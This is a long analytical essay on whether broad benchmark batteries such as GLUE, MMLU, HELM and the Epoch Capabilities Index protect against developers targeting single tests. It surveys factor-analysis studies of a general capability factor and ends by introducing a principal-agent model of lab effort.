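# Broad evaluation batteries as a defense against optimization toward single benchmarks

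## What a battery is and why it might resist gaming

A battery is a collection of benchmarks on which researchers evaluate each AI model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as five hundred exam questions scored by the share a model answers correctly. Researchers and customers compare models by these scores, and companies publish them when they release a model, so developers want high ones. Many developers tune their models toward the benchmarks on which others will judge them, and a high score on one benchmark may then be weak evidence of what else the model can do. One proposed defense is to use a broad battery, on the theory that the only practical way to raise scores on many different tests at once is to build a more capable model.

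A driving test illustrates the problem. Examiners in a small town use the same three routes every year. A learner practices only on those routes, memorizes where the half-hidden stop sign is and which lane to take at the roundabout, and passes with high marks. In the next town, she drives about as well as she did a month earlier. If the examiners tested her in forty towns, she could still memorize every route, but at some point it would be less work to learn to drive.

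A component is a benchmark in a battery, or a task that the battery scores separately. A battery's breadth depends on both how many components it has and how different the abilities they test are, so a battery of forty arithmetic tests has very little breadth. Targeting is work that a developer does to raise the score on a known component, whether or not it improves anything else. The learner was targeting, even though her lessons may also have taught her something about roundabouts. General capability is ability that shows across many tasks, including tasks that no one trained or tested for.

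### From single tests to batteries

Well-known benchmarks of the early to mid-2010s, such as ImageNet for recognizing images and SQuAD for answering questions about a passage, gave each model one score for one task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) describes how, as general-purpose methods displaced systems built for a single task, researchers began to build tests that gave each model a list of scores.

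GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) became the standard example of a battery. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled nine English tasks from existing datasets, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. Its aggregation rule, meaning the way a battery combines component scores into one score or ranking, was to rank models by the plain average of their nine task scores. The paper also gave an early reason to think that a broad battery would reward knowledge that transfers between tasks. Some tasks had plenty of training data (393,000 examples in one case) and others had very little (634 in another). A developer could train a separate model for each task, but Wang, Singh and colleagues expected that approach to be uncompetitive, because doing well on the tasks with little data would require knowledge learned elsewhere.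 This argument depends more on scarce data than on the number of tasks, and the paper's first results gave it only mild support, with models trained on all nine tasks together slightly outperforming models trained on each one separately.

Scores then climbed fast. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, reported a best average of 70.0 when GLUE launched and 83.9 in May 2019. To see how much room remained, they gave the tasks to crowd workers, who learned each one from brief instructions and twenty examples and averaged 87.1. By early July the best model had reached 88.4. Much of this gain came from larger models first trained on huge amounts of ordinary text, the kind of progress a defender of breadth would hope to see. But on GLUE's diagnostic set of hand-written sentence pairs, models scored 0.42 on a correlation measure where people scored 0.80. Those people were language researchers,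 not crowd workers, so the gap somewhat overstates the human advantage, but it is still hard to reconcile with the claim that models had overtaken people at understanding English.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with *SuperGLUE*, which they intended as a "simple, hard-to-game measure" of progress. It has eight components, one fewer than GLUE. They put out an open call for tasks, received about thirty proposals, and rejected tasks that were too easy for existing models or too hard for untrained people. They also added new task formats, preferred tasks with private test labels, and tightened the rules for submissions. Difficulty was at least as important to the design as breadth.

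They also recorded a clear case of teams targeting a single component of GLUE, a task that asked which noun a pronoun refers to. For a long time no one made real progress on it. Many teams submitted the most common answer for every item and relied on the other eight tasks to raise their average. Then several groups worked out a heuristic for generating extra training examples, and accuracy rose to 90.4%, compared with roughly 96% for people. The score alone does not show how much the models learned about pronouns in general.

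A model passed SuperGLUE's human baseline less than two years after the benchmark's release. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa in first place with an average score of 90.3, against a human baseline of 89.8, though the model did not beat the baseline on every task. By then, the field had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as markers of general progress. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of general-purpose benchmarks, attributes this to their wide range of tasks.

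In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took the quick saturation as a sign that these tests missed important parts of language understanding. Their battery, MMLU, has 57 components and 15,908 multiple-choice questions, drawn largely from practice exams in subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. GLUE and SuperGLUE came with training data that teams were expected to use, so some targeting was intended. In MMLU, by contrast, a model sees at most five worked examples per subject before it answers. The researchers argued that testing models this way on a diverse set of tasks keeps them from scoring well through "spurious cues," accidental patterns in a dataset that give away the answer. They also valued breadth because it helps reveal blind spots. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, averaged 43.9%,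 but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where guessing yields 25%.

The collections kept growing. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on 42 datasets, and projects such as BIG-bench in 2022 gathered tasks into shared repositories so that anyone could run them.

### HELM and the purpose of breadth

The most deliberately designed battery of this period is HELM, from Liang and colleagues at Stanford. It has 42 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as answering questions about news in English. On 16 core scenarios, the team measured seven metrics: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes such as typos, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and metric. The other 26 scenarios test specific skills and risks, such as reasoning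 or the reproduction of copyrighted text.

The team mapped everything one might want to test and then picked a subset, so that anyone can see what was left out. They call this "recognition of incompleteness," and they note that the first version covers only English and has no medical, financial or customer-service text. Such frankness is unusual for a battery. The gaps matter because the case for breadth depends on the components representing the abilities people care about.

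HELM's other contribution was coverage. Before it, the average model had results on just 17.9% of the core scenarios, even counting those scattered across other papers. Two prominent models, Google's T5 and one from Anthropic, had no datasets in common in their original publications. HELM ran 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions and raised the figure to 96.0%. Such breadth is expensive for the evaluator too, as HELM took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 hours of GPU time.

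HELM's stated purpose is transparency, and for the most part its creators did not offer it as a defense against gaming. In a shorter account of the project, *Language Models are Changing AI*, Bommasani, Liang and Lee describe HELM as a map of the world of language models. The HELM paper does cite the maxim that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," but it uses the maxim to argue that each dataset should measure what it claims to measure. It does not suggest that 42 datasets together would be harder to game than one. The paper also discusses contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It collects the evidence known to its creators and concludes that the extent of the problem, and the damage to their results, was largely unclear. It does not claim that breadth solves the problem.

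HELM prevents one kind of gaming, whether or not it was designed to. Developers who choose which tests to report and how to run them can pick the ones that make their model look good. How a test is run can change the score a lot. Meta's OPT model scored 79.1% on one commonsense benchmark when the evaluators showed it each answer option separately, and 30.2% when they showed the options together, as in an exam. Common tests run under common conditions remove that choice, but they don't stop a developer from training toward those tests.

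HELM also does not give a single score. Liang and colleagues note that in a broad enough battery, one model is almost never better than another on everything, and they left the choice of an overall number to later work (HELM has since changed its aggregation rule). But a developer who wants to come first needs a ranking, and other organizations publish such rankings.

### Turning many benchmarks into one number

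The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a current example of a composite. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares it to an IQ test because it should capture a broad ability that is useful across many tasks. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, sorts them into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (in which a model acts over many steps), knowledge and writing.

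A plain average would not work here, because different models have taken different tests, and 60% on a hard test means more than 60% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with a method close to the one that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Every model *m* gets a capability number *C*, and every benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* on the same scale and a slope *α*. The expected score is

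$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but it barely distinguishes between models whose capability is far above or below its difficulty.

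All of these numbers are estimated from benchmark scores. The original paper took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. Epoch now fits the same formula with Bayesian statistics, which also gives an uncertainty range for each model, and includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

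Because a model's capability number has to fit all its scores at once, one inflated score can raise it only partly. The rest of the inflation appears as a gap between the score the formula predicts and the model's actual score. Ho and colleagues found that some Anthropic models beat their predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimize for different things. The gaps don't show whether a company targeted a benchmark or made an honest decision to build a better coding model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the capability number accounts for about 81% of the variation, on average.

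The breadth of such an index is easy to overstate. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves makes it count about twice as much in the fit without testing anything new. The choice of benchmarks also matters, which is why Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate scores for areas such as mathematics. Epoch AI lists among the index's limitations that developers can optimize a model for specific benchmarks without making it better across the board, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) do so more aggressively. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more basic objection that the index tracks a tendency to score highly across benchmarks, which is at best a distorted reflection of general capability.

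### The argument in steps

Neither HELM nor the ECI, then, comes with a worked-out case that breadth defeats gaming. That case is still worth stating as strongly as possible. It runs:

1. A model's battery score rises either through general capability or through targeting.
2. General capability lifts all components at once, while targeting lifts one.
3. The cost of targeting therefore grows with breadth.
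4. The components represent the abilities that matter.
5. So, beyond some breadth, optimizing the battery comes close to optimizing general capability.

In a hypothetical example, a developer can spend $1 million to add ten points to any one component by targeting it, or $30 million to add ten points to every component by improving the model in general. On a battery of five components, targeting all of them costs $5 million, so a developer who cares only about the score will do that. General improvement is cheaper on any battery with more than 30 components, such as one with 42, where targeting them all would cost $42 million.

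The $30 million in the example raises every benchmark score by ten points only if there is a general capability to improve. If models instead have several loosely connected abilities, a developer may have to pay to improve each one, and the argument could fail. The next section, *Whether general capability is one ability or many*, covers the evidence.

The $1 million per component is the most doubtful figure. If a technique that works on one component can be reused on the next for a few thousand dollars, targeting all 42 costs little more than targeting one, and no realistic breadth will make general improvement cheaper than targeting. That is probably the most serious objection to using breadth as a defense, and *Ways to target every component* discusses it in full. A developer may also not have to pay for the whole battery if a few components are enough to win under a given aggregation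 rule, as *How many components must be targeted to top a ranking* discusses. *How breadth changes what it pays a developer to improve* works through formal models of a developer who divides effort between what a test rewards and what it misses.

The argument starts by treating gaming the battery and improving the model as alternatives, but they may partly be the same activity. This doubt favors batteries, because a developer who targets a hundred varied components may end up with a model that is better at things no one tested. *Whether training on many tasks improves untested ones* covers the experiments on this. *What no component measures* discusses whether the components represent the abilities that matter, which HELM carefully avoids claiming. The argument's conclusion can be checked against experience, since developers have been optimizing for broad batteries for years, and *What has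 happened to broad batteries in use* reviews that record.

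## Whether general capability is one ability or many

The case for breadth depends on whether a single ability explains a model's scores on many benchmarks. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor explains this pattern, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across tests. AI researchers now apply the same statistics to models' benchmark scores. They almost always find a large general factor, but they disagree about what it is.

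### Principal components and factors on a small table

Suppose five models take three benchmarks.

| Model | Math | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 70 | 70 |

Models that do well in one column mostly do well in the others. Math and coding correlate at 0.92, and law correlates with each at 0.84, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

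Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes this pattern. The analyst first rescales each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variance. Here the best weights are 0.58 for math, 0.58 for coding and 0.56 for law, which is close to a plain average. This weighted sum, the first principal component, has a variance of 2.73, or 91% of the three columns' total variance of 3. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variance and has no correlation with the first. It contrasts law with the other two subjects and accounts for 6%. The third contrasts math with coding and accounts for the last 3%.

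If the columns had nothing to do with one another, each component would get about a third. For a battery of *K* benchmarks in which every pair correlates at *r* (zero or above), the arithmetic is

$$\text{share of the first component} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

so a high share is mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation.

Factor analysis starts from a claim about where scores come from:

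$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s standardized score on benchmark *j*, *g* is the model's level of the general factor, and the loading *λ* measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The last term, *e*, is everything specific to that benchmark, including luck. If this equation is right, two benchmarks correlate only because both depend on *g*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. The three correlations in the small table then give loadings of 0.96 for math, 0.96 for coding and 0.87 for law. Squaring 0.87 gives 0.76, so about a quarter of the variation in the law scores is specific to law. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the factor accounts for 87% of the variance. PCA gave a slightly higher figure because a principal component also includes some of the variation specific to each benchmark.

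Some studies report the factor's share of "common variance," which leaves out the variance specific to individual benchmarks, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable. Small tables can also produce a large first component by chance. The standard check is parallel analysis, in which the analyst generates many random tables of the same shape and keeps a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in nearly all of them.

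### What the studies find

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis on scores published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models under uniform conditions. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration, and kept the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Because the last two studies both use Artificial Analysis data, they aren't fully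 independent confirmations.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five of his core benchmarks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran their own tests, which cost more than $300,000. They gave eight models agentic tasks from 54 benchmarks, twice each, with two different harnesses (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools).

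| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Share of the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Those created since 2023, from a pool of 39 | PCA | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | PCA | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Shi and colleagues | 16 configurations of 8 models | 54 | PCA | 67.1% across benchmarks, 32.0% across single tasks |

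For comparison, Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for batteries of human mental tests. By this measure AI models are more one-dimensional than people are.

The spread from 50% to 90% comes partly from the choice of benchmarks. Krakauer's five benchmarks are all text and cover general knowledge, grade-school math, competition math, short programs and graduate-level science. Burnham's pool also includes video questions, computer use and a factory-building game. The first component's share of the variance can also change a lot within one dataset. When Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), only nine models had complete scores, and the first component explained 62% of the variance (3.73 out of 6). In his data, MMLU-Pro has almost no correlation (0.04) with the short-programs benchmark.

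Older studies disagree even about the number of factors. According to Zhu, one group found three factors among 29 models on 27 tasks, and another found eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks. The groups disagree partly because they used different rules to decide which factors to keep.

The gap between 67.1% and 32.0% in the Harbor data deserves more attention than the range across studies because both figures come from the same models. Based on the arithmetic alone, I think averaging explains most of the gap. If any two tasks correlate at 0.3, whether or not they are in the same benchmark, then the averages of two 50-task benchmarks correlate at 50 × 0.3 / (1 + 49 × 0.3), or 0.96. Differences specific to single tasks cancel out, leaving the weak common tendency. So a strong general factor can exist across benchmarks even if a model solves one task and fails the next for reasons that have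 little to do with its general ability.

The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method of evaluation, objects to using factor analysis to identify models' abilities. Factor analysis detects only differences between the models in the sample, so an ability that every model has, or that none has, produces no factor. The team also finds it inconsistent to credit models with one to three underlying abilities while everyone complains that their abilities are jagged. This second objection seems too strong, because if all models are jagged in the same places, a single dimension can still describe how they differ from one another. But it does follow that a large general factor is no evidence against weaknesses that all models share. The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance and rates how much of each a task demands. This avoids the dependence on the sample but makes the results depend on the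 judgment of whoever writes the list.

### How correlation shrinks a battery

When benchmarks correlate, a battery has fewer separate measurements in it than its list of components suggests. One way to count them is the participation ratio, which Krakauer uses:

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_k v_k\right)^2}{\sum_k v_k^2}$$

where *v* is the variance of each principal component. The ratio is 1 when one component has all the variance and *K* when all *K* components have equal shares. The three benchmarks in the small table come out at 1.2. When every pair of benchmarks correlates at the same *r*, the formula reduces to

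$$d = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,r^2}$$

which gives these effective numbers of benchmarks:

| Correlation between each pair | 5 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | 100 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

When benchmarks correlate at 0.5, their effective number never exceeds 4, however many there are. Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79 on average, which puts their effective number near 1.5. A twentieth benchmark that resembles the other nineteen therefore adds very little breadth, while one that correlates weakly with them adds a good deal.

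As another check, Shi and colleagues picked benchmarks one at a time, choosing those whose model rankings differed most from the rankings already chosen. After twelve picks, each of the remaining 42 benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7 or more with at least one of the twelve. A benchmark's difficulty was a poor guide to whether it added new information. BigCodeBench, a hard programming test, was largely predictable from the others, while FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialized work in finance and biology, were not. Tasks within a benchmark were also redundant, as rankings based on three well-chosen tasks had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full benchmark's ranking.

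These figures probably overstate the redundancy for the comparisons that matter most to developers, which are among the three or four leading models. The eight models in the study range from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, and almost any test will rank a very small model below a very large one. Rankings of the leading models may differ much more from one benchmark to the next.

Single tasks again look less alike than whole benchmarks. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has about eight effective dimensions and BigCodeBench about 29. The largest component accounts for 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified and 16.5% in BigCodeBench. Some of the smaller components are interpretable. On SWE-bench Verified, the second component almost perfectly separates pre-2025 coding agents from later ones, which *BenchScope* attributes to a change in how agents find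 their way around a codebase. But a component's meaning depends on which models are in the sample, so it can change when new models are added.

Effective breadth measures how much a benchmark adds to a ranking of existing models, not how much work a developer would have to do to target it. If each current model gets similar marks on an American law exam and a German one, the second exam adds almost nothing to the ranking. But training a model on ten thousand American practice questions may not raise its German mark, so a developer might still have to target each exam separately. Conversely, two math benchmarks may correlate weakly because both are short and noisy, yet one batch of training data could raise scores on both. Twenty correlated benchmarks may carry the information of two or three and take anywhere from two to twenty times as much work to target as one.

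Redundancy can even help a battery, because a score that a developer has pushed up on its own will stand out from the scores on related benchmarks. *What has happened to broad batteries in use* describes Epoch AI's test for benchmarks that developers have optimized for.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham offers two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers work on many of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

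Suppose pupils who get good marks in French also tend to get good marks in chemistry and piano. Some children may learn faster than others, or some parents may hire tutors in all three subjects while others hire none. Both explanations could produce the same marks, but we could tell them apart by seeing what happens to the piano marks when a family stops hiring the piano tutor.

The algebra is equally unhelpful. Let *B* stand for the total effort that went into model *i*, and suppose that developers divide their effort among abilities in roughly fixed proportions. Then the score on benchmark *j* is

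$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j B_i + e_{ij}$$

which is the factor model with a different letter in it. Both PCA and factor analysis work only from the table of scores. They can recover the common column, but nothing in the table reveals whether it contains ability or money.

The last section's $30 million option, which raised every score at once, exists in the deep world but not in the contingent one, where the money would not improve abilities outside the battery. In the contingent world, a high average would still be accurate about the abilities that the battery tests, but it wouldn't support any inference about others.

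AI's history includes both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played at a superhuman level and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized systems at many language tasks that no one had trained them for separately. In most current models, work on one ability probably improves others too, but not as much.

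### Release dates and model size

Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone makes scores correlate. Zhu found that the leading factor tracks release date closely, with the date accounting for about half of its variation. Krakauer also found that it tracks release date closely. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed only how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77% on his five benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. When Zhu made a similar adjustment, the leading factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the size of the effect is unclear.

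This adjustment accounts for release date but not for budget, so what remains after it does not prove the deep world. Two models released in the same month can come from one company with billions to spend on data and another with very little, and the richer company's model will tend to be better at everything in either world.

Model size raises the same difficulty. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for the number of parameters. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 entries on the same leaderboard and found that one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark explained the scores best. The general factor rose very consistently with size,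 but gains from scaling on one benchmark can come with losses on another. Many of the entries are modified copies of a small number of base models, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of entries.

A correlation between benchmark scores and model size is weak evidence that general capability is one ability, since enlarging a model is a single change that raises many scores. The evidence is weak because developers who can afford large models can also afford training data for every subject, which could raise the same scores.

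### Claudiness

Burnham's second component is his main evidence for the contingent world. It gives positive weight to benchmarks on which a model operates a computer or completes office tasks, and negative weight to video, visual physics puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. To Burnham, a high score suggested a model that was good at agentic work and bad at vision and math. A colleague recognized the pattern as Claude, Anthropic's model, and Burnham named the component "Claudiness." The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest all come from OpenAI.

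Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced math. If one ability determined all the scores, a company's priorities shouldn't affect them this way. The pattern fits the view that developers have to invest in math separately.

The evidence is weak, as Burnham says himself. In a parallel analysis, the component was only borderline distinguishable from random noise. He also estimated missing scores, and chose the component's name after seeing which models scored high on it. Models from one company also share training data, methods and staff, so they could resemble one another without any deliberate choice about math. Even if the component is real, it is small. A small dimension of company style, alongside a general factor that explains half the variance, is what one would expect if capability were mostly general with some specialization.

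### Change over time

Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. He runs a separate PCA on the models from each of several periods. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance on the five core benchmarks. From April to September 2024 it accounts for 77%. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it falls from 92% to 80% and then to 64% for models released from September 2024 on, when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1. He argues that all abilities rose together in the first period because every company followed the same recipe of making bigger models and training them on more text, and that models then started to differ in more than one way as companies specialized, with new architectures, long reasoning and tools.

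This explanation fits the contingent world, but it rests on very little data. The first two figures come from seven models each. The 64% comes from four models and four benchmarks, too few for parallel analysis. Krakauer could run that check on seven groups of models, and a second component did not pass it in any of them. When he instead adds models to one growing table in order of release, the first component on the four benchmarks never falls below 90%.

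Ceiling effects could also explain the decline. By late 2024 the leading models were near the top of the scale on some of these benchmarks, and when every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are mostly noise, which doesn't correlate across benchmarks. Zhu's July 2026 snapshot, taken long after the supposed decline, uses newer and harder benchmarks. Its first component explains 79.4% of the variance, and no second factor passes parallel analysis.

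Krakauer also reports that once he removes the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets this as a trade-off between abilities. Most of this effect is arithmetic, because his first component is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, and subtracting the average from five numbers leaves remainders that sum to zero. Five such columns with equal spread correlate at −0.25 on average whether or not any trade-off exists. The individual correlations may be more informative. Competition math still correlates with graduate science (0.59), and grade-school math with short programs (0.53), which suggests clusters of related skills under the general factor.

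### When two tests of the same battery disagree

Zhu's study has the best design of the group, with hypotheses and thresholds fixed before the analysis. Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic, meant to stand in for paid professional work, and Zhu asked whether they measure anything the other eight don't.

The first test was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. They don't, because parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after the adjustment for release date.

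In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven, first using only their average and then using three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores on the economic benchmarks, and the three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its uncertainty range excludes zero, and a gain also appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks unrelated to economic work.

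The two tests can disagree because they have different thresholds. With 96 rows, a second component needs a variance of about 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, and the second component had 0.91. The prediction test requires only a small, reliable improvement. So when parallel analysis finds one factor, there may still be other abilities that are too small to detect with this much data. The improvement in prediction also depends on the statistical method. It appears with the linear methods that predicted best and reverses with methods based on decision trees.

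One number captures most of what distinguishes current models, and the separate scores add a little more, so the result falls somewhere between one ability and many. But the test only measures how well some benchmarks predict others from the same leaderboard. Whenever Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the eleven. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once, which would have been a harder and more relevant test.

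### Whether the factor would survive heavy targeting

All these studies describe models as developers have built them so far. Krakauer points out that companies optimize against known benchmarks, while most people who take IQ tests don't train for them. More optimization of this kind would change the correlations, and whether they rise or fall depends on how developers do it.

If twelve benchmarks correlate at 0.79, like Zhu's, the first component explains about 81% of the variance. Suppose developers then begin to target benchmarks, each choosing more or less at random, until targeting doubles the variance of each benchmark's scores. Because the added variation is unrelated from one benchmark to the next, the correlations would halve and the first component would fall to about 45%, a drop that an analyst would notice.

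Suppose instead that every developer targets all twelve benchmarks in proportion to its budget, and that this adds the same amount of variation as in the first case. All columns now share the added variation, so the average correlation and the first component's share of the variance both rise to about 0.9. The general factor looks stronger, although no developer has improved anything outside the battery.

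The second case should worry defenders of broad batteries more, because it is what a rational developer facing one would do. A strong general factor can then appear even if gaming succeeds completely. Zhu cites a similar result for a price index built from benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year. A distortion that affects all models alike barely changes their ranking, and correlations between benchmarks wouldn't reveal it either.

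### Tests that could separate the two worlds

Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, which no developer has trained for, and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. It should if the general factor reflects a deep underlying ability, but if the factor is contingent on what developers choose to train for, the correlation should be weak at best. He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the supply of benchmarks available for the test.

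Haznitrama and colleagues gave language models three tests adapted from ones psychologists use on people: pattern puzzles in a grid, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of eleven standard benchmarks. Developers have little commercial reason to train models on card sorting, so this is some evidence that general capability is one ability. But the picture version of the pattern puzzles hardly correlated with the general average (0.09), even though it correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, across six models. Models in this study were much worse with images than with text, so the low correlation may reflect difficulty interpreting images more than a separate reasoning ability. All of these correlations are tentative because they come from ten models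 or fewer.

Researchers can test this more directly by training a model on one set of tasks and measuring what happens on others. *Whether training on many tasks improves untested ones* covers these experiments. They have a clear advantage over any analysis of leaderboards, because the experimenter decides where the effort goes and *B* can't rise on every ability at once.

Developers run informal versions of the same experiment whenever they neglect an area. If a company spent nothing extra on math for two years and its models still kept pace with the rest of the industry, that would be strong evidence for the deep world. Burnham tries to make this kind of inference about Claude and gets the opposite result. To make it convincing, he would need to know how much Anthropic spent on math, and companies don't publish that.

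## How breadth changes what it pays a developer to improve

A battery changes which spending pays off for a developer. The first section described a choice between spending $1 million to target one component and $30 million to improve everything. That example assumed that targeting one component does not change the cost of targeting the next. Economists have a more flexible model for such choices, and researchers have recently applied it to benchmarks.

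### Paying for several tasks at once

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employer who pays a worker for a job with several parts. The employer (the "principal") can't see how the worker (the "agent") divides her time. He sees only measures of the results, each of which depends on both her effort and luck. He announces how much each measure will add to her pay, and she then chooses the mix of effort that suits her best.

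Suppose a school pays a teacher a bonus for every point her pupils gain on a spelling test and a reading test. Her hours are limited, so a bigger bonus for spelling leads her to spend less time on reading, and the school can end up with worse readers while paying her more. She also dislikes risk, so if spelling scores vary a lot from year to year for reasons she can't control, the school has to pay her more on average to make up for the unpredictable income that a large spelling bonus brings. The best bonuses therefore depend on how much the school values each result, how easily her effort can improve it, and how noisy the test is. *What no component measures* covers the harder case in which part of the job has no test.

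An AI model's evaluator is in the school's position, and its developer is in the teacher's. Nobody pays developers per benchmark point, but developers want high scores, so each component's weight in the overall score works like a bonus rate.

### The model applied to benchmarks

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt this model to AI. They apply it to single test items, but the algebra is the same for the components of a battery. A lab chooses how much to do of several activities, such as pretraining (learning from large amounts of general text), supervised fine-tuning (learning from examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for correct answers). Its scores are

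$$y = Aa + \varepsilon$$

Here *a* lists the effort put into each activity, and *y* lists the scores. The matrix *A* has a row for each component and a column for each activity. Each entry is the number of points that one unit of the activity adds to the component. The last term, *ε*, is luck. Its covariance matrix *Σ* shows how noisy each component is and whether good luck on one tends to come with good luck on another.

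Effort costs the lab ½*aᵀCa*, where *C* is a matrix of costs. This cost is quadratic, so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the one before. The evaluator publishes a single score, *vᵀy*, where *v* is the list of weights. For a plain average of *k* components, every weight is 1/*k*.

The lab wants a high score at low cost and dislikes risk to a degree *r*, so it maximizes

$$v^{\top}Aa - \tfrac{1}{2}a^{\top}Ca - \tfrac{r}{2}v^{\top}\Sigma v$$

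The last term doesn't depend on effort. The lab adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains, which happens at *a\** = *C*⁻¹*Aᵀv*. In words, it works hardest on the activities that cheaply raise heavily weighted components. Its expected scores are then *Mv*, where

$$M = AC^{-1}A^{\top}$$

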